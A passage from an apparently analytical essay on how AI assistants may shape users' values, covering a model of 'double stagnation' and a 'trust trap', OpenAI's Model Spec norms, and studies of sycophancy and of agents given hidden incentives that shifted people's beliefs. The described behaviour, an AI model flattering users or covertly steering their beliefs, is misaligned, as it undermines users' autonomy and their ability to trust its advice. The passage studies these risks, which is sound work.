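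Gârbacea recommends *bounded personalization*, in which a system adapts freely to each user's preferences about tone and detail, adapts with safeguards on topics that involve values, and keeps the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want in practice, since both would have a system learn individual preferences within limits that no single user can remove. They disagree mainly about what justifies the limits.

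### When the norms change as well

Social norms change too, and assistants may affect how fast. In the basic model of Tomašev and colleagues, each person's values follow the values $E$ that suit her circumstances, while her assistant pulls her back towards an outdated picture of her. In an extension, Tomašev and colleagues let $E$ respond to people in turn, moving towards the population's average values at a rate κ, as institutions do when they adapt to public opinion. If outside events alone would move $E$ at speed $v$, it now settles at the speed

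$$\frac{v}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)},$$

where $w$ is how fast people learn from their circumstances, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user. Suppose κ equals $w$. Without assistants, norms change at half the speed $v$, because institutions wait for people to catch up. With α equal to λ, as in the default settings, they change at a third of it. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*.

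People in the model use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values. They therefore keep trusting an assistant that is out of date in the same way as they are, and don't escape by giving it up. Sycophancy would make this *trust trap* worse by hiding any mismatch.

Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user's values are far from $E$, the values that suit present circumstances. In their simulation, this let people adapt after a sudden change in norms, and it worked better when the assistant also updated its picture of the user faster. But a real assistant would have to know $E$, which is what people argue about when norms are changing. Another extension of the model, relevant to the norm-based alternative, shows that when developers write one set of values into every assistant, those values pull all users in the same direction and make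 subcultures less distinct. These results follow from the equations, and α, the strength of the pull, is assumed, not measured in real users.

### What OpenAI's rules say

Some developers now publish the norms they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) commits the company not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

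Another rule concerns the model's own conduct rather than what people do with the models. In its summary of the Spec, OpenAI compares the model to "a high-integrity human assistant" that helps users make their own best decisions and avoids steering them with an agenda. This is a norm for a role, much like those Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. It also resembles the covertness test, but it would be hard to apply to influence that nobody planned. For example, a model that has learned to agree with people because they rated agreement highly may have no agenda in the ordinary sense.

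Evidence on how well models follow such rules is mostly indirect, and not encouraging. The GPT-4o update and Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of models both suggest that sycophancy is hard to avoid. But neither measures manipulation itself, and a model can flatter someone without changing what they want.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tries to measure manipulation more directly, using shifts in users' beliefs to test whether an interface that exposes a model's manipulative tactics can protect people from them. It builds on an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday advice. The researchers gave the agents those incentives deliberately, so the experiment shows what AI can do to people but not how often ordinary assistants do it. A shift in belief isn't evidence of manipulation by itself, because an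 honest assistant that corrected someone's exaggerated fear of flying would cause one too.
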